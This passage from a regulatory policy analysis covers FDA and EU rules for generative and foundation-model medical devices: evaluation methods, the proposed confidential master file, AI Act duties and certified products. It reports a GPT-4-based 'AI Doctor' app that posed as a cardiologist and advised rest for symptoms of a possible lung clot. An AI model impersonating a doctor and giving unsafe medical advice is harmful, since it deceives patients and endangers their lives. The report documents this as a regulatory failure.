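1. **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on past patients' data. It can show whether a draft report matches what doctors eventually found, but not how a busy radiologist would use the draft.
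2. **Shadow deployment** runs the device on current patients while hiding its output from those treating them. It reveals problems with live data, such as missing or mislabelled scans, at no risk to the patient.
3. **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors. They suit a chatbot that takes histories and have little to offer an imaging tool.
4. **Clinician adjudication** has doctors judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the output came from. The result depends on how far the doctors agree with one another.
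5. **A prospective study** follows patients from the moment the device enters their care. If the study assigns patients at random, it can show whether they fare better with the device than without it.

A device would not always need the fifth. The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, and advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department is high risk. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much testing it would expect at each level of risk.

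The agency has also not settled what standard a model must meet. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible benchmarks, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds a third from the same agency paper, the care that patients would otherwise receive, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The choice can decide whether a tool passes. For example, a tool that finds 85% of tumours would fail against specialists who find 92% but pass against generalists who find 75%.

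If a radiologist will check every draft, the FDA might judge the radiologist and the device as a team. The team won't necessarily outperform both of its members working alone. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

The FDA also asks how many cases clinical confirmation should include. Lenz considers this the real difficulty. She thinks the new terms add little, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already carry out. She also objects that the FDA does not discuss how a company should set the design requirements that determine its pass marks. A robustness specification would partly fill this gap.

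Human graders are expensive, and the paper allows for a language model to mark the answers, provided it is independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Separate ownership may not be enough, because language models from different companies make some of the same mistakes, so an AI examiner could accept an error it would have made itself. A tester would want doctors to re-mark a sample of the answers, especially those that passed.

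### Does an exam predict as much for a model?

A licensing exam covers a tiny part of medicine, but a doctor's score is still some evidence of their ability in the rest, because examiners can assume so much about every candidate. Anyone who can choose the right antibiotic also knows that a chest X-ray does not show the knee, and has spent years on wards supervised by senior colleagues. The exam can therefore skip the knowledge that all candidates share and sample what varies between them.

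Examiners can't safely leave anything untested in a model. Xian and colleagues suggest showing a model a chest X-ray and asking about a knee injury, to see whether it points out the mismatch, a test that would be absurd to give a doctor. Fraser cites a study in which leading models described medical images that nobody had given them, at rates between 0% and 100% depending on the model and the instructions. Pan and colleagues similarly found that models that would comfortably pass the USMLE changed correct answers when the question was altered. Rittenberg and colleagues compare the mistakes of AI models to human gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement. That comparison fits some mistakes, but not the ones an exam is least likely to catch.

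The proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel first requires a model to reach a median human score. Models already score above 90% on USMLE-style questions, so this requirement will exclude very few of them. Most of the screening has to happen during the supervised period.

A period of supervision can't rule out a low rate of serious errors. By the rule of three, a model that handles 1,000 supervised cases without a serious error could still have a true error rate of 3 in 1,000. A doctor with that rate who saw 4,000 patients a year would make about 12 serious errors a year. A model with the same rate that handled a million visits would make about 3,000, and many of them might be the same error. We accept a short probation for doctors partly because each doctor can harm only a limited number of patients.

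The analogy with licensing clinicians still has some merit. Examiners can test a model on 100,000 questions overnight, which they could not do with a doctor, and every copy of the same version has the same weights. If they used that capacity to test what they take for granted in people, they could learn more about a model than they learn about a human candidate. The FDA's elements on scope and reproducibility are a start. The other parts of licensing, such as a limited scope, supervised early use and the power to withdraw permission, do not depend on models resembling people.

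The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to the word "competency". Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the FDA to judge performance, reliability, limitations and safety under defined conditions of use, and to avoid broad claims of "generalized 'competency'". The Chamber wants devices tested on specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate, with a statement of where they are unreliable. Fraser, a cardiologist with no stake in the FDA's rules, objects more generally to describing software in human terms, because he thinks such language dulls the critical judgement of the doctors who use it.

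The FDA arguably already proposes much of this. It would test the finished device for its intended use, and the Chamber's example tasks overlap with the ten elements. Chevon Rariy, who sits on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, defends the comparison with clinicians on other grounds. She told Craven that generative AI tools "behave more like learning systems rather than static devices" and so need continuing evaluation. They may well need it, but a model in use does not learn from its patients unless someone retrains it or gives it a store of past cases, and the comparison with a doctor gaining experience can obscure that.

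The Chamber is right about the word "competent", which suggests that a device can handle cases nobody tested. The evidence on altered questions casts doubt on that. A certificate that listed tasks, conditions, numbers of cases and failure rates would be harder to misread. The broader tests should stay, though, because a company that tested its chatbot only on chosen tasks would never find out what it does when a patient asks about something else.

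### What evidence cleared devices have had

All of these schemes would require more evidence than most AI devices on the American market have needed. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and explicitly reported that none was done for 218 (24%). Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study and 12 a randomised one. Results were available by sex for 29% of the 505 and by age for 23%.

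Public summaries omit some information, so the FDA's reviewers may have seen more evidence. A missing clinical study is also not always a problem, since a tool that measures organ volume may need only a technical comparison with measurements by hand. Still, for most of these products, a hospital could not have found out whether the device works equally well for women.

Medical Economics' *Medicine is flying blind on AI* describes a report from a 2024 summit organised by JAMA. According to the report, most AI tools enter practice with minimal testing and almost no evaluation afterwards, and FDA clearance does not necessarily require evidence of better patient outcomes.

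## The FDA's proposed confidential file on foundation models

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested a Foundation Model Device Master File. A developer would describe its model to the agency in confidence, and device makers could cite that description in their own applications. The file is meant to address the problem that an FDA reviewer can have every test result for a device and still know little about the model inside it. For example, if Company A applies to sell its nodule detector and the reviewer asks which hospitals' scans the university used for pretraining, Company A may not know, and the university has no part in the application. Of the FDA's ideas, this comes closest to a review of the base model, but it is far from certification.

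### How master files work today

The FDA already keeps master files for companies that supply drug and device makers. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a firm that makes gel capsules. It may not want to tell the drug companies that buy its capsules what is in them, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess a drug sold in one. So the capsule maker sends the details straight to the agency. Suppliers of plastics and coatings for medical implants can do the same. The process goes like this:

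1. The supplier files its confidential information. No law obliges it to, and the FDA does not approve or reject the file.
2. The supplier writes a letter allowing the FDA to consult the file on behalf of a particular customer.
3. The customer cites the file in its own application and attaches the letter.
4. An FDA reviewer reads the relevant parts while assessing that application. Until somebody cites the file, the agency normally has no reason to open it.
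5. If the reviewer finds a gap, the FDA takes up the details with the supplier. The customer learns that the file has a problem, but not what the problem is.

A company that relies on a supplier's master file still has to test its own product. Moulding and sterilising can change a plastic, so an implant maker has to test the finished implant even if the FDA has a detailed file on the raw material. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because it can change how a pretrained model behaves.

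Lawyers had suggested extending the system to AI before the FDA published its paper. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) considered drug companies that rely on an outside developer's model. The developer might be unable, for technical or commercial reasons, to give the drug company enough access, and a "model master file" would let the FDA see information that the drug company could not.

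### What a developer would file

The FDA seems to have had this idea for devices by 2024. Innolitics reports that when it first consulted the FDA about a foundation model that year, the meeting minutes show that the agency suggested a master file for a model used as a component of someone else's device. The agency's draft guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, did not directly address third-party or open-source foundation models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The 2026 paper turned the FDA's suggestion into a public proposal.

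The steps would stay the same. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Hall Render, gives the fullest account of the proposal. Either the model's developer or a platform provider (a company that offers models to customers through its own service) could submit the file. Device makers would get permission to cite it, and reviewers would consult it alongside each application. The left column of the table lists the contents the FDA suggests, and the right column gives an invented question that each might help a reviewer answer about one of the chest-CT products.

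| Suggested content | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Does the model take in the whole scan, or separate slices that might each show only part of a nodule? |
| Origin of the training data | Did the university train on any of the scans that Company A used for testing? |
| Supported uses and known limitations | Is Company B using the model on contrast scans when the university tested it only on scans without contrast? |
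| Known failures in health care | Does the model tend to miss nodules that touch the chest wall? |
| Results on medical benchmarks, including subgroups | Was the base model already weaker for women before fine-tuning? |
| Guardrails (built-in limits on what a model will produce) | Could a filter on violent content block a draft report about a gunshot wound? |
| Commitments to give notice of updates | Will the device maker hear of a change before it reaches patients? |
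| Availability of audit logs | After an error, can anyone establish which version produced the output? |

Such information could help a reviewer choose better tests. Suppose the university's file shows that one manufacturer's scanners produced only 1% of the pretraining scans. Company A's trial might include only a dozen nodules scanned on those machines, too few to reveal a weakness. A reviewer who knew this could ask for 200. A detector that finds 95% of nodules overall but only 80% on those machines would find about 160 of the 200, rather than the 190 expected from its overall rate.

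Hall Render adds that a shared file could cut duplicate submissions and make reviews more consistent when several device makers use the same model. Another possible benefit, which might matter more, is that the FDA could warn device makers of a fault in a model they share. Each application that cites a file links a device to its base model, so the FDA would gradually build a list of products that use the same weights. The list would be incomplete because citing a file is optional.

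Developers could use model cards to submit their information, according to Covington, so the files could vary in quality as much as model cards do. Developers would have more reason to be careful with the FDA than on their own websites, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. That discourages lying, but it wouldn't uncover faults that developers have never looked for.

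### How it falls short of certification

Unlike a certification scheme, the FDA proposal sets no requirements for a model to meet. A file would have the same status however good the model was and however well the developer described it. Applied Clinical Trials notes that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

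An evaluator under the Chinese standard runs and fine-tunes the model, but the American reviewer might receive only documents. The file therefore takes few enough resources to be realistic. The FDA could probably start without new legislation because the master file programme already exists, though the agency has not taken a position on this.

Developers would probably be tempted to advertise that their model is "on file with the FDA", which would be true but would give a hospital almost no information.

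A more serious weakness is that the file keeps its contents from the company responsible for the device. If the university's file shows that the model often misses nodules near the chest wall, the FDA reviewer will know, but Company A, which writes the warnings and answers radiologists' complaints, may not. The reviewer can give a strong hint by asking Company A to test nodules in that position. But no reviewer will think to hint at every weakness, and once the device is on sale there may be no reviewer reading the file. Secrecy matters less for a gel capsule, because a drug company can test the finished pill thoroughly without knowing the capsule's recipe, while a model is much harder to test thoroughly without knowing where it is likely to fail.

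Device makers can try to get the same information by contract. Hall Render advises them to review their agreements with model suppliers for transparency, version control, audit rights, notice of updates and help after an incident. A large company might get such terms from a supplier that wants its business, but Company A downloaded its weights under a standard licence and has nobody to negotiate with.

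### What the chest-CT companies would save

The FDA's paper is about devices that generate content, so strictly it doesn't cover the products of Companies A, B and C, which sell software that marks, sorts or scores. But the existing master file programme isn't limited to generative AI, so the university could file there anyway. Suppose it does, and gives all three companies permission to cite the file.

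| Company | Work the file could save | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A (lung nodules) | Finding out and documenting how the university built and trained the model | Documenting its own training scans, choosing the alert threshold, and testing on nodules across scanners and patient groups |
| B (blood clots) | The same | The same kind of testing for clots, on contrast scans that the university may never have used |
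| C (five-year cancer risk) | The same | Following patients to see who develops cancer, and checking that the predicted risks match |

The saving is nearly the same for all three, because it comes from paperwork about the history of the foundation model they share. The remaining work is more expensive and differs for each product. Company A might be able to use the university's subgroup results to plan its trial, but it could not submit them as proof that its detector works for women, because it has changed the model's weights.

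The hospital gains nothing from the file because it submits no application to the FDA that could cite the file. The discussion paper is about tools that generate text, and the hospital's report-drafting tool is the only one of the four that does so.

A company that trains its own foundation model hardly needs a master file. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists two Aidoc products for sorting CT scans, cleared in January and February 2026, whose public summaries state that they use a foundation model. Aidoc built that model itself, so it can answer a reviewer's questions directly. If master files never become common, companies that can afford to pretrain their own models will be best placed to satisfy the FDA.

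### What the industry, doctors and hospitals want

Patients, healthcare providers, device companies and others submitted more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Much of the argument is about who should be responsible for a device and how to test it, which affects the master file indirectly.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has taken the clearest position on model developers. Before the 2026 paper, it asked the FDA to exempt them from the quality-system rules for devices, which require a device maker to control design changes, check its suppliers and investigate complaints. CTA has an interest in the outcome because its members include several leading developers of general-purpose models, as it told the FDA in comments on the agency's draft guidance (CTA, 2025). In a separate letter on generative AI,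 CTA also asked the FDA to concentrate on high-risk uses and build on existing frameworks.

The requested exemption from the FDA's quality rules would treat model developers much like companies that make only components, which the rules generally leave out already. A voluntary file is consistent with that exemption. But combining them would leave the file weak where device makers most need it, because a developer could promise in the file to announce every update without any quality system requiring it to have a working procedure for doing so.

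AdvaMed, the main lobby group for device makers, argued after the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting that the agency already had enough power to regulate generative AI. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the FDA to update its routes to market, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). AdvaMed should find the proposed confidential file easy to accept because it would use an existing filing system. Radiologists who want the routes to market changed would probably see it as a small step.

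The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents model providers as well as device makers and health systems. In its October comments, it insisted that the FDA develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies rather than alone. If the FDA ever specified what a master file must contain, the Chamber would probably want to help write the requirements.

Healthcare providers want developers to take on duties that a voluntary file would not impose, however dangerous the device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. In its December 2025 *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association called for risk-based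 standards for measuring devices after hospitals start using them, to apply to developers as well as vendors. By its own summary, the American Medical Association's response to the 2026 paper also favours oversight in proportion to risk.

Hospitals and patients would not be able to read the file either, because only the FDA would have access. It therefore will not replace the 31 facts that certified record systems had to disclose about their predictive tools, which hospitals are about to lose.

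### Why would a developer file?

The main objection is that model developers may have "limited incentive to disclose." The FDA acknowledged this when it asked the public what would make a voluntary master file useful.

AI developers have less incentive to file than makers of gel capsules do. A capsule maker that files gains a customer for every drug application that cites its file, and sells a capsule with every dose. The university, by contrast, gives its weights away. A large AI company does sell access to its models, but medical device makers are probably a small part of its business. To serve them this way, it would have to record its model's failures in a government file and keep the file current. It might also have to promise notice of updates, which Google does not currently do in its terms for MedGemma.

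In an invented example, the university spends $150,000 preparing the file and $30,000 a year keeping it current, a total of $300,000 over five years. Each device maker that cites the file saves $60,000. Companies A, B and C would together save $180,000, which is less than the file costs. Ten device makers would save $600,000, twice the cost, but the university would receive none of it.

The university could charge for permission, though. At $40,000 a letter, ten device makers would pay $400,000, which would cover the university's costs with $100,000 to spare and still leave each device maker $20,000 better off. Charging is easier with a master file than with a published certificate, because device makers need the holder's letter to cite the file, while anyone can read a published certificate for free.

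Innolitics, whose clients would benefit from easier reviews, thinks disclosure could become a selling point, because customers should prefer developers who give the FDA what it needs to clear their products more easily. That is plausible, but confidentiality weakens the incentive. If device makers could read the files, they would choose the models with the best ones, and a developer that disclosed nothing would look suspicious. With confidential files, device makers can see only that a file exists. They can't tell a thin file on a weak model from a thorough file on a strong one, at least until an application that relies on the file runs into trouble.

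Innolitics also suggests that developers publish the same information in their model cards. This would let customers compare models, and it seems better for anything that isn't a trade secret. A developer could publish its subgroup results and known failures, and reserve the confidential file for details of its data and training method.

Developers also have a legal worry. The file's suggested contents include supported uses and results on medical benchmarks, which the FDA could take as signs of a medical purpose. A developer that has disclaimed any clinical purpose may not want to send the device regulator a list of medical tasks its model does well. Hall Render sees the file as a way for developers to take part in device regulation without becoming the sponsor of a device. That view would be much more convincing if the FDA promised not to treat a master file as evidence of intended use.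 The FDA would give up little by making this promise, and without it many company lawyers will advise against filing.

Device makers could also put pressure on model developers to file. The FDA might ask for more testing when a device uses a model with no file, much as St John Lynch and colleagues advise testing for the worst case. Device makers would then have a financial reason to favour developers who file. But the burden would fall first on small companies with no influence over their suppliers, and some of them might give up on a good open model because its creators had no time for paperwork.

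Congress could instead require disclosure. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in March, suggests that some members are interested in the subject. A compulsory file would solve the incentive problem for companies that sell models, but it would do little about a research group that released its weights three years ago and has since disbanded.

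### Open models with no company behind them

Under its proposal, the FDA would expect developers or platform providers to file. If the chest-CT model's creators have moved to other jobs and the university has no budget for the model, neither is an obvious candidate. A website that hosts the download could perhaps count as a platform, but its operators know no more about the training scans than Company A does.

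Somebody else could supply part of the file, because anyone can examine open weights:

| Content | Who could supply it without the university? |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Anyone with the weights and the published code |
| Origin of the training data | Nobody, beyond what the university has published |
| Failures and subgroup results | Anyone with suitable labelled scans |
| Guardrails | Anyone, by testing; an image model may have none |
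| Notice of updates | Unnecessary for a downloaded copy, though someone would have to pass on news of faults |
| Audit logs | Each device maker, since it runs the model itself |

Companies A, B and C could pay a laboratory or a professional society to do this work and hold the file for them. Such a file might cover weaknesses more fully than the developer's own, since outsiders have less reason to overlook them. But it would lack information about the training data, which device makers find hardest to get by other means.

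Confidentiality, the main attraction of a master file, also matters much less for an open model. The weights are already public, and a university that wants people to use its model can usually publish a description of the data, leaving out anything that would identify patients or break its agreements with hospitals. Device makers could attach that description to their applications without asking permission. An abandoned open model lacks someone with the time and money to write the description and keep it up to date. A small grant to the original team before it disbands would probably do more good than a master file.

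## What European law asks of model providers and device makers

The FDA's confidential file would be voluntary, and model developers may see little reason to submit one. The European Union already requires some disclosure under the AI Act, which isn't specific to medicine. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, while the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) puts duties on device makers. Together, the two laws determine what a device maker has a right to know about the model it builds on, which is probably almost nothing in the case of the university's chest-CT weights.

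### What model providers must hand over

In the AI Act, a model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation of its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
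- give a separate set of information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The second duty matters most to a device maker. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information the provider must supply, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of weights, input and output formats, licence, and the tools needed to integrate it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training and test data and how it selected them.

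The annex doesn't require results by patient group or a list of known failures. But Article 53 also requires the information to give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a device maker could argue that a known weakness with one manufacturer's scanners should be included. The provider may still withhold trade secrets.

Model providers must include evaluation results only in the documentation for the authorities, which are the Commission's AI Office and national regulators but not notified bodies. Unlike an FDA reviewer with access to a confidential file, a notified body may know only what the device maker tells it about the base model.

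It is also unclear how far these documents must help companies comply with medical device law. Recital 101, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says they should help companies meet their obligations "under this or other regulations", which would include the MDR. But Article 53 mentions only obligations under the AI Act, and a preamble cannot create a duty that the article leaves out.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without payment, and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

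The exemption is based on the idea that open models are already transparent, but a device maker can have a model's weights without being told what data it was trained on. MedGemma probably does not qualify, even though anyone can download it, because Google's licence forbids some uses and lets Google end the agreement.

### Is a medical image model "general-purpose"?

All these duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

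The university's model does not generate any of these, and its training probably would not involve enough computation to meet the threshold either. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) describes a similar real model, RETFound, which has about 300 million weights and was trained on 1.6 million retinal images. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each piece of input. If the developers split every image into 200 patches and went through the collection 1,000 times, they would have used about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

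The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller model still counts if it is unusually general. RETFound's developers have adapted their model to grade diabetic eye disease and to predict heart attacks, heart failure and strokes, but it seems more natural to see these as uses of one narrow skill, reading a retinal photograph, than as distinct tasks. The Commission's examples support that view. It would exclude a model that only fills in missing parts of images, even one trained with ten times the threshold. Many medical image models learn by doing this, though nobody uses them for it afterwards. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so whether RETFound counts remains open.

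MedGemma is more likely to qualify, since it generates text and has about four billion weights. The Act's preamble treats a billion or more weights, combined with large-scale training, as a sign of generality. The result is rather odd for medicine, because the Act requires more documentation from the developer of a general chatbot than from a university whose model only interprets chest scans.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

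Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a model provider itself if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A device maker often cannot know the original figure. In that case, it may instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for most models is 10²³ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

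Hardly any device maker will reach that threshold. If a hospital fine-tunes a language model with four billion weights on 100,000 radiology reports of about 1,000 word fragments each, three passes through the reports take about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The hospital would need more than 450 million reports to reach the threshold. Even then, it would only have to document its own changes and the new training data.

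A company also becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it builds a model into a European product and the model's developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A small company could easily overlook this, so a device maker should check the licence for such an exclusion before it starts work.

The high threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines make anyone responsible for updating a model's documentation after lighter fine-tuning. This matters more when the fine-tuning is done by someone between the original developer and the device maker, because a device maker has to document its own product anyway. If Company A built a device on an outside developer's variant of MedGemma, Google's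 documents would describe the original model, and the variant's author might not owe Company A any documents. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes more generally that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles set out in the Act.

### What the device maker must do

Under the MDR, the device maker is responsible for the whole product, including the parts it downloaded. It must define the intended purpose, manage the risks, provide clinical evidence and monitor the device after sale. Onitiu and colleagues think this process is very hard to apply to language models.

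The AI Act will add a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), AI medical devices are high-risk if a notified body has to assess them, which covers everything in classes IIa, IIb and III. The duties would very probably apply to companies A, B and C. They would not apply to the hospital's report-drafting tool, which also gets the least outside review under device law, because notified bodies do not assess devices that hospitals make for their own use.

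The high-risk duties cover data quality, risk management, documentation, human oversight, logging, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Device makers already do much of this under the MDR, and the notified body will check both sets of requirements in one assessment. Two of the new provisions could affect the base model.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria. Company A can show that the scans it used for fine-tuning meet these criteria. It is unclear from the wording whether the company must also show this for the university's pretraining scans, which it has never seen. If it must, many open models will be unusable in European devices unless their developers voluntarily document their pretraining data.

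The second is Article 25(4), which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended in July. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the device maker that sets out the information, technical access and other help the device maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus also made breaches punishable by fines. Components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The table shows what this means for different kinds of base model.

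| Base model | Information for device makers under Article 53 | Written agreement under Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, commercial | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose, open-source | No, unless it has systemic risk | Yes |
| Specialised medical, commercial | No | Yes |
| Specialised medical, open-source | No | No |

The university's weights belong in the last row if its licence is free enough to qualify. The second row may be hard to apply, because a developer whose open model has a million downloads can't negotiate with every user. It is uncertain whether a standard licence with some documentation attached would count as a written agreement.

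The Omnibus also removes one obstacle to better testing. Developers of AI models may now process sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias and they apply strict safeguards. The university could use this permission to check its model for uneven performance, but the Omnibus does not require it to.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

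The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the assessment system were not ready. The duties now have two start dates, depending on the product, and the later date applies to medical devices.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
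| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies for medical devices to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| **2 August 2028** | **High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices** |

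Article 25(4) is one of the high-risk rules, so device makers cannot rely on it until August 2028 either.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device before the deadline, it can keep selling that device without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. If Company A starts selling its nodule detector in July 2028, it could avoid the duties for years. It would also have a reason to keep an outdated base model, because replacing it might well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could matter a lot in countries where the state runs most hospitals.

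### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act?

Device makers wanted to comply with one law instead of two. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), had asked for device law to contain all the AI requirements. The European Parliament supported a similar change during the Omnibus negotiations, but the final text included it only for machinery.

The Omnibus makes a smaller concession by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. Article 25 is among the provisions the Commission may limit. The case for limiting model suppliers' duties under that article looks weak, because the MDR gives device makers no comparable right to information from them.

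In December 2025, the Commission published a separate proposal to revise the MDR, which could bring a larger change. According to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, it would remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk rules, though the Commission could later bring some back. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, written after the May 2026 political deal on the Omnibus, describes the revision as still forthcoming and its effect as dependent on the final text. Until lawmakers adopt it, device makers have to prepare for both the MDR and the AI Act.

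A good argument for the proposal is that two overlapping sets of paperwork do not make a nodule detector safer. But if the high-risk rules no longer covered medical devices, device makers would lose Article 25(4), the only provision that obliges suppliers of specialised models to help them. The duties in Article 53 would presumably remain, because they apply to models rather than devices. Lawmakers could replace Article 25(4) with a similar duty in the revised MDR.

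### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed is a useful example of how European device law handles a product built on someone else's language model. Doctors ask a question about diagnosis or treatment, and the software answers in ordinary language with references. In 2025 a notified body certified it in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Ventilators and infusion pumps are in the same class, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

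The product uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of checked medical sources for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The answer therefore depends less on what the model learned in training, and doctors can check the references. The answer can still misstate a passage or leave out something important. Fraser identifies the model as "ChatGPT4.0", but the exact version is unclear because OpenAI has sold several models under the GPT-4 name.

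The public accounts contain little about what the notified body examined. *Medical co-pilot* (2025), an announcement by the German engineering association VDE, names neither the notified body nor the language model. It describes the preparation of a quality management system and technical documentation, which notified bodies normally review. It also mentions "rigorous testing" of the software but gives no results. VDE is not a neutral source, because it advised the company on certification and co-founded the testing centre that wrote the software.

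The notified body probably knew little about the base model. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's weights or training data, and the AI Act's documentation duties did not begin until August 2025, four months after VDE's announcement. OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The company behind Prof. Valmed may have obtained more information under a contract, but no law entitled it to that information. The notified body could still judge the finished product by checking whether its answers matched the sources.

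There is little later evidence. Fraser cites a study in which Prof. Valmed was no better than a general language model at suggesting rare rheumatological diagnoses. The study tested a hard task in one specialty, so it can't show how the tool handles everyday questions. A device doesn't have to outperform a general chatbot to be certified, but the result gives hospitals a reason not to assume that a certified product is more accurate than an uncertified one.

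The case shows that a notified body will certify a language-model product even if the underlying model has no certificate, and for a much broader purpose than the narrow tasks of Aidoc's and a2z's products. Few companies have followed. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes the company's clinical coding assistant as only the second language-model product to obtain a class II certificate.

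### Health apps that disclaim medical advice

Many more companies have skipped certification. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) list 16 health applications based on language models that they found in app stores and on the web, mostly in November 2024. None had approval as a medical device in the EU or the United States. Some may not have needed it, since the list includes a tool for clinical documentation, but several offered to assess symptoms or suggest diagnoses.

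Their main example is Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from a Hong Kong company with an estimated five million or more downloads. When users first open the app, they see a notice that it is no substitute for professional medical advice. They can then ask questions of an "AI Doctor" that runs on GPT-4 and introduces itself as, for example, a cardiologist. The researchers described a passenger with chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, which are warning signs of a blood clot in the lung. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. It also gave inadequate advice in the two other cases they tried. Three conversations are too few to establish an error rate, but a real passenger with a clot who followed this advice could have died.

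Freyer and colleagues argue that the app is legally a medical device despite the notice, because the company presents it as serving a medical purpose. This seems right. A disclaimer is more convincing from a developer that supplies raw weights than from a company selling conversations with a "cardiologist". The app still reached millions of people, and the researchers blame both the developers and the app stores, which they say failed in their legal duty to keep unsafe medical products out.

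Public evidence that European authorities have since acted against this app or others like it is hard to find. Legislators have done more to help companies that want to comply. The Omnibus requires every EU country to have access by August 2027 to at least one "regulatory sandbox" for AI, in which companies test new products under official supervision. Freyer and colleagues support sandboxes, though these will do little about companies that never contact a regulator.

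Certifying GPT-4 would not have stopped the app either, and the app's maker might have advertised the certificate. The supplier of a hosted model can act more directly by cutting off a customer that uses the model to impersonate a doctor. App stores could also ask for a device certificate before listing any app that offers diagnoses.

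## Who could run a certification scheme

Nobody in Europe or the United States has the job of certifying base weights. A certifier would need some legal power, engineers who can test a model, access to the weights and to patients' data, independence from the developers it judges, and funding. The table compares six candidates.

| Candidate | Legal power | Technical skill | Access to weights and patient data | Independence | Who pays |
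|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical regulator | Strong over devices, weak over base models | Experienced reviewers, but too few of them | Can demand evidence about a device, but usually needs the developer's consent to see a base model | High, though politicians can interfere | Taxpayers and applicants |
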